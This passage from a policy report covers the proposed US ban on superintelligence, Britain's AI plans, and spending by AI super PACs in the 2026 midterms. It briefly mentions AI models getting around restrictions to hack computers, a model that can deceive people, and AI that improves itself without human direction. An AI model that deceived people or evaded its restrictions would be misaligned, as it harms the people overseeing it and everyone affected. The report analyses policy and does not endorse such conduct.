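The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy an AI system with any of six precursor characteristics, and the ban covers use inside a company. The first characteristic is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Del Schlangen argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that today's leading models already have it. The bill's sponsors wrote in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the six. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies are developing today.

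Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In American law, a person who knows of a serious risk and ignores it is reckless. An engineer who kept working on a model after a test suggested that it could deceive people could therefore face prison, even if they never intended to build a superintelligence.

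The sponsors' public statements give a partial answer. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs" from the technology. He and Sanders also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after making it safe. They cited current models' abilities as their reason for acting, so they would probably not object to the bill covering some of those models.

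This answers the charge that the bill would ban AI in general, but not that it is badly drafted. If possessing a system with one listed trait is a crime, a company commits the crime before the department can help it remove the trait. Vague wording is especially dangerous in a criminal law because American courts can strike down a statute that does not clearly define what it forbids. Schlangen notes that people could argue over whether the doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR estimated counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and the answer could determine whether someone goes to prison.

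His objection to punishing potential harm is weaker, because a law meant to prevent extinction has to apply before the harm occurs. A licensing law needs a test that people can apply before they act, such as a limit on computing power, even if that test is crude. The phrase "could lead to superintelligence" doesn't give them one.

Casar has since proposed something narrower. In November he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. When asked how the bill would work, he referred to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

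AI self-improvement is hard to define in law because companies move gradually from researchers using AI to write code to systems that run the research themselves. A rule could require a person to approve each new training run, though approval could become a formality if nobody understood what the AI had proposed. Another option is the compulsory waiting period that Amodei wants before a company uses a new model for AI research. It would slow self-improvement without defining it, and an inspector could check compliance from the dates.

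### Control by citizens or by an agency

When Sanders announced the ban, he said, "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future." His bill gives most of the continuing power to a government department, but Congress would make the most important decision itself by permanently forbidding superintelligence, which the department could not license. This would give the public, through its elected representatives, a veto before development, a stronger form of control than anything in California or New York. The department would still decide which systems came close enough to superintelligence to be illegal, which companies received charters and when the pause ended.

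The agency's advisers would be AI experts. The sponsors' summary mentions no referendum or citizens' assembly, and no seats for workers or people who live near data centres. Citizens could presumably comment on proposed rules, as they can with most federal agencies, and the agency would have to consider their comments but would not have to follow them.

The president would choose the head of the department, subject to the Senate's approval. A president who, like Trump, saw AI as a race to be won could appoint someone who granted every charter, while one who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty, because the pause lasts until the department is fully staffed. In both cases the public's control would depend on the next presidential election. Congress could reduce this dependence by giving the pause a fixed length that only a new vote could extend, or by letting an assembly of citizens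 set the limits that the department enforces.

Even so, an agency that can refuse permission has more power over AI companies than any American public body has now. Casar said that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". People outside the United States would gain least. They would be protected too if the ban worked, but their only influence would be through a treaty negotiated by their governments.

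### Britain's bill and Burnham's compact

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) notes that Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligence. The government did not introduce it, and British bills without government support rarely become law. Andrea Miotti's group, ControlAI, has spent several years persuading members of parliament one at a time. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Some of these supporters, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, sit in the unelected House of Lords.

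In a statement on 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on the subject.

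The danger he described is close to the one Casar wants to ban, but he has not proposed a ban or given any British body the power to stop a training run. A parliamentary committee asked in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. There is a practical reason for this order: the leading developers are American and Chinese, and a purely British licence would not reach most of their training. But Parliament may then have to wait for governments it cannot influence. The principle that "humans must keep control" also does not specify which humans, so control by a company's executives or a dictator could satisfy it.

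### Whether one kind of law has crowded out the other

If attention to catastrophe crowded out present harms, legislatures that acted on the first should have neglected the second. The main cases look like this:

| Place | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier safety law in 2025; law on independent reviewers in 2026 | Other AI laws in 2025; worker protections in 2026 |
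| European Union | Duties for models with systemic risk began on schedule | Duties for high-risk uses postponed; "nudification" apps banned |
| US Congress | Bills, but no law like California's | A 2025 law against sexual images shared without consent, including deepfakes |
| Britain | Proposed international compact | A 2025 law against creating sexual deepfakes of adults without consent |

California is the clearest evidence that laws on catastrophic risk don't crowd out laws on present harms. SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws the state enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Newsom also signed new protections for workers in September 2026, the same month as the kill-switch order, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). But California has a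 full-time legislature with a large staff, and a smaller state might not manage both. New York's case is also mixed, because the RAISE Act itself does not address bias. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, so catastrophic risk is still the exception.

In Congress, the same people have sponsored bills on both catastrophic risk and present harms. Seven weeks before he and Sanders introduced their ban, Casar proposed a measure for workers threatened by mass unemployment (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The summary of the ban doesn't mention surveillance, deepfakes or electricity costs, which Ocasio-Cortez had raised in March. Concern about extinction may have displaced these issues from Sanders's agenda,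 or he may have put different subjects in different bills.

Europe comes closest to the pattern critics fear. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses would require companies that sell AI for hiring, credit or education to check for problems such as discrimination. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Job applicants must therefore wait at least sixteen more months for these protections. The duties for models with systemic risk, however, had already started, and the Commission can now fine companies over how they handle catastrophic risks.

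But the European Commission justified the delay by citing the burden on business and unfinished technical standards, not by arguing that extinction mattered more. The duties for the largest models affect a handful of companies, while the high-risk rules affect thousands, many of them European, so many more firms had a reason to ask for time. The same amendment also banned AI that undresses people in photographs without their consent or produces images of child sexual abuse. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Lawmakers could agree on it quickly because the harm is easy to define, the victims are known and few respectable businesses would defend the product.

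Federal efforts to override state AI laws threaten protections against both catastrophic risk and present harms. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. But on 11 December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, but agencies could challenge SB 53 or the RAISE Act on the same grounds. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

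A federal bargain could make one kind of law directly displace the other. Several drafts in Congress now include safety provisions. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, summarises a "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act" that begins with frontier AI governance and defines catastrophic risk. A proposal from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office combines rules on children's use of chatbots with federal tests for loss of control. Another Blackburn bill, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, would make companies report layoffs caused by AI, and its full name includes the goal of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

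If Congress required strict tests for weapons capability and, in return for the industry's support, cancelled every state law on AI, the country might be safer from an engineered virus, but a woman in Colorado rejected by a hiring program would lose the state law written to protect her. Prominent safety groups, which are among the people most worried about catastrophe, rejected this kind of bargain when they opposed the draft that Anton Leicht favoured.

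## How election campaigns have used catastrophic risk

Whether Congress strikes such a bargain depends on who sits in it, and both sides of the argument over AI spent heavily to influence the 2026 midterm elections for Congress. Many donors gave because they feared catastrophe, but voters heard far more about data centres, jobs and billionaires. Democrats won both houses by wide margins on 3 November and will take control in January 2027.

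### Who paid for the campaigns

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. The best-known network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It favors light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. Its main rival, Public First, favors stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

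In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) identifies a third camp, the "AI populists", who object less to the technology than to the people who control it. Their groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and mostly try to defeat candidates rather than elect them.

By Gage's count, the groups that want stronger rules had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, more than the industry-backed groups' $27.9 million. In July, however, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had described safety groups as far behind in fundraising. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. A separate tracker that Stan cites put the total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

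But a large AI company paid for much of the pro-safety campaign. The researcher Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Even so, a gift that pays for a nonprofit's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

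### Advertisements that left AI out

Leading the Future often campaigned on subjects other than AI. One of its affiliates, American Mission, paid for an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly, according to a CNN report carried by KION. By mid-March, American Mission accounted for more than three quarters of AI-related PAC spending in Texas's congressional races, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

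A donor can help elect a friendly legislator without persuading voters to share the donor's views on AI. The cryptocurrency industry had already shown that this approach could work. NOTUS reports that the industry's super PACs spent more than $130 million on the 2024 general elections and helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Josh Vlasto, who had advised the main cryptocurrency super PAC, now co-leads Leading the Future.

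The method also makes the results hard to interpret. If a candidate wins after advertisements about Trump or immigration, the victory is not evidence of what voters think of AI, even if an AI company's president paid for the advertisements.

### Alex Bores's campaign

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law. Bores, a computer engineer who had once worked for the data company Palantir, ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million, or 42 percent, to support or oppose Bores.

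Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* describes the eight-point plan for federal AI policy that Bores published in February. The plan would have extended the RAISE Act's original requirements for reporting and independent safety testing to the whole country. It also called for talks with China and for contingency plans, including a kill switch in case development turned catastrophic. Bores criticised the federal government's "let it rip" approach and said that most Americans "want a say in AI". His platform included catastrophic risk, but he presented it as a matter of public control and standing up to the industry's donors.

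His opponents attacked his past instead. CNN's David Wright describes one advertisement that focused on Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator said. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was among the donors to the network that paid for the advertisement. City & State (2026) reported that Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter alleging that the advertisement was false, but that the super PAC kept running it.

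Some of the advertisements did mention AI. ArcaMax quotes one that cited Bores's past support from the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" The Anthropic-backed network told voters that Bores "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written a law to put safeguards on it. Neither side's advertisement disputed that AI needed safeguards.

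| Who spent | Purpose | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8 million |
| Public First | For Bores | $13 million to $15 million |
| Public First and allied groups together | For Bores | $18 million to $19 million |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

These figures come from Stan, City & State, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* and Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). They differ partly because some reporters counted only Public First, while others also counted other groups, such as one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

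Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator whom the retiring congressman and Governor Kathy Hochul had endorsed. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39 percent and Bores 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores.

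It is therefore a mistake to treat the result as a defeat for AI regulation. Nor was it simply a win for industry money, since Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much on him as Leading the Future spent against him. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was expected to win anyway. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" in comments republished by Encode AI, a group that favours regulation. He thought the campaign had shown other politicians that safety donors would defend them, but a primary in one Manhattan district cannot show whether it eased those politicians' fears.

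In his concession speech, Bores said he had not entered the race "to make a point about AI". According to Fortune, he blamed "oligarchs hell-bent on preventing any regulation" of their industry for turning the race into a test case. On 15 September, twelve days after his joint statement with other state legislators, he launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. He told Gioino (2026), "Give the American people a say in how AI develops."

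Who Decides had raised $10 million and wanted $20 million more in 2027. It plans to work through existing organisations in 11 battleground states and help them agree on a minimum set of demands. Bores said that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since his defeat, and that 16 members of Congress had done so since Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a week earlier. All were Democrats. Bores wants the public to have a "say" mainly through elected representatives who pass stricter laws. This goes further than consultation, but he has not proposed that citizens themselves vote on whether a company may train its next model.

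Gioino compares AI to gun control, where most Americans have wanted stricter laws for decades but Congress has rarely acted. Who Decides tries to avoid the same outcome by organising people who already agree.

### What candidates warned voters about

*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions, as a striking exception in the campaign, a Montana advertisement featuring the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. In almost half of the key battleground races, the Democrats' House campaign committee posted suggested messages about AI and data centres for allied groups to use. The usual attack was that a Republican had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data-centre developers.

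Candidates used electricity bills and data centres to attack their opponents' records. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her rival, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Sherrod Brown, running again in Ohio, made Senator Jon Husted's support for data-centre expansion a major theme of his campaign. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited by Merchant (2026) in *A generative election*.

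The law firm WilmerHale observed in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Promises about jobs were harder to make. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared spending years learning a trade that AI would then take over. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that when Mamo was asked what politicians could offer them, he admitted he did not think there was "a robust policy response" yet. Protecting children is an easier message because few candidates will argue against it, and both sides used it in Manhattan.

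Republicans were divided. A super PAC backed by Donald Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Common Dreams reported that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, supported a "Citizen Bill of Rights for AI" with privacy protections and limits on data centres. Right-wing populists such as DeSantis and Steve Bannon share the left's hostility to AI companies, though DeSantis's proposal is mostly about protecting people who use AI or live near data centres.

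Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, represent the other wing. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The Trump administration argues that state rules hold back an industry that national security depends on. Neither man was on the ballot in November, so voters could not judge that position directly, though many were judging Trump's presidency as a whole.

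Six weeks before the election, Sanders tried to make the larger danger a campaign issue when he and Greg Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*.

### How much AI mattered to voters

The polls seem to contradict one another:

| Pollster | What voters told them | Result for AI |
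|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times*/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | Less than 0.5 percent |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3 percent |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1 percent, in last place |
| Blue Rose Research, by June | The importance of 39 issues | 29th, after the biggest rise of any issue |
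| NBC News, exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 56 percent said they were a crucial or major factor |

The first three results come from questions that required voters to prioritise issues, so they don't count a voter who cares about AI but cares more about prices. In the exit poll, that voter could call both important. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, pointed out that AI had the lowest rating of the five issues in that poll. Merchant, who writes critically about the industry, called it "nonsense" to conclude that AI and data centres did not matter much, and argued that voters connect AI with inequality and billionaires' influence on elections. Both could be right, because AI can matter to most voters even if very few choose a candidate mainly because of it.

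A small group of voters who care strongly about one issue can swing a close race. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House race and 1 percent, or 3,000, choose on AI alone. If they would otherwise have split evenly, but 2,400 back the candidate who wants stricter rules and 600 back the opponent, that candidate's margin improves by 1,800 votes, or 0.6 points. That would decide only a very close race. The issue would have almost no effect if most of these voters would have backed the same candidate anyway.

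Technology and AI ranked sixth among Democrats' advertising topics, ahead of crime, which suggests that campaign strategists thought the subject was worth the money. They may have based that judgment on private tests, but it could still be wrong.

There is less public evidence on which messages work. Brent Buchanan, the Republican pollster who runs Cygnal, ran focus groups in which people called data centres "soulless". When he told them that the buildings help run services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some replied that those services already worked well and asked why anyone needed more data centres. Their response suggests that this defence of the industry persuades poorly, but a focus group is small and cannot show how a message changes votes. A better test would randomly assign similar voters to see either Christiano's warning or an advertisement about electricity bills, then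 compare how each group planned to vote.

### Backing winners and changing votes

Both networks had strong results in the primaries. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had won every race it entered except Bores's.

A network can easily build such a record without changing any votes. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI groups usually support incumbents, who nearly always win. If each of Leading the Future's 26 candidates who had faced voters had a 95 percent chance of winning without its help, about 25 would have won anyway.

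Leading the Future found the general election harder and did badly. It spent $4.8 million on Graham, who lost, and Gage reports it also lost its two other competitive races against Democrats, in Montana and North Carolina. It had avoided such races until late October. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

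The populists had the best record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, and so did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Husted was on both lists, so the two groups targeted ten candidates in total. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave.

The Democrats that Public First supported won and most of its Republicans lost, which shows how strong the wave was. In one Florida district, it backed a Republican while Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. A voter's party seems to have mattered much more than which AI network paid for the advertisements.

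The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, lost to Angela Gonzales Torres, a challenger from his left. His defeat is more informative because the national swing to the Democrats cannot explain it. Torres had attacked him for taking money from an AI super PAC, so the issue may have helped her, but a single race is not enough to separate its effect from that of her other criticisms or of discontent with incumbents.

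Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim's view fits the polls better. Even Merchant, who counts AI among the election's biggest losers, thinks most voters were more concerned about prices, corruption and Trump.

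Campaign spending can also influence politicians it never targets. Leading the Future wanted legislators to fear an expensive attack if they regulated AI, and Hashim expects them to fear it less now. He predicts that Congress will pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, though Trump would still have to sign it. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that voters backed guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. If Congress acts on that interpretation, the election will have affected AI policy even if the issue swayed few voters.

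### The votes on data centres

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the industry. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

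This is much better evidence of an effect than a super PAC's record, because the question was specific and voters could not answer it by party label. But the measures are not a national sample, because they reach the ballot where a project or an organised campaign has already caused a dispute, and almost 20 of the 41 were in Ohio. Mamo, who advised Democrats, warned against treating them as a national mandate, since some places want the investment.

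The AI Now Institute promoted a discussion of the results under the heading "Americans vote down data centers, AI and oligarchy". The claim about data centres is accurate for the places that voted. The claim about oligarchy has some support, since James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas after attacking Elon Musk for spending $212 million on his opponent. But no measure was about AI itself, and the reasons people gave, such as electricity bills, water and the local environment, apply to a data centre whatever it computes.

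Some voters may still have been expressing a wider fear. Persily thought that executives' warnings about job losses and other risks had made people more anxious about AI, and that this anxiety affected how they saw the buildings. Mamo said that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". If so, warnings of catastrophe could have helped to win votes on zoning even when nobody mentioned extinction, but nobody has measured how many.

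The measures could also slow frontier AI, whatever the voters' reasons. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

### Whether voters consented to the risk

Under Olle Häggström's condition for legitimate consent, AI risk must be central to the campaign and voters must be well informed about it. The midterms met neither requirement. Less than half a percent of voters named AI as their most important issue, and most of what candidates told them about AI concerned buildings, bills and jobs.

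Bores's primary came closest to making AI a central issue, at least in spending, but it did little to inform voters. People who opposed Bores over the RAISE Act told Manhattan voters about Palantir and Bankman-Fried instead. Voters also had no clear choice on AI, because both leading candidates wanted stricter rules. Someone who wanted to stop the development of superintelligence could have voted for either Lasher or Bores, and so could someone who only wanted better testing.

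The local measures met more of the requirements of a fair vote. Residents faced one clear question about something that would affect them, and many of the results were binding. But a town's vote on a data centre can't settle how much risk of extinction the world should accept.

Neither the companies nor their opponents can therefore claim a mandate from voters on whether the companies should continue. Leading the Future and Public First both say they will campaign again in 2028, and Bores hopes Who Decides will have helped to set the agenda by then. A presidential election would suit Häggström's condition better, since the winner would negotiate any treaty and appoint the head of any new agency. But voters could use it to say whether to allow more powerful AI only if the main candidates disagreed on that question and said what they thought the danger was.
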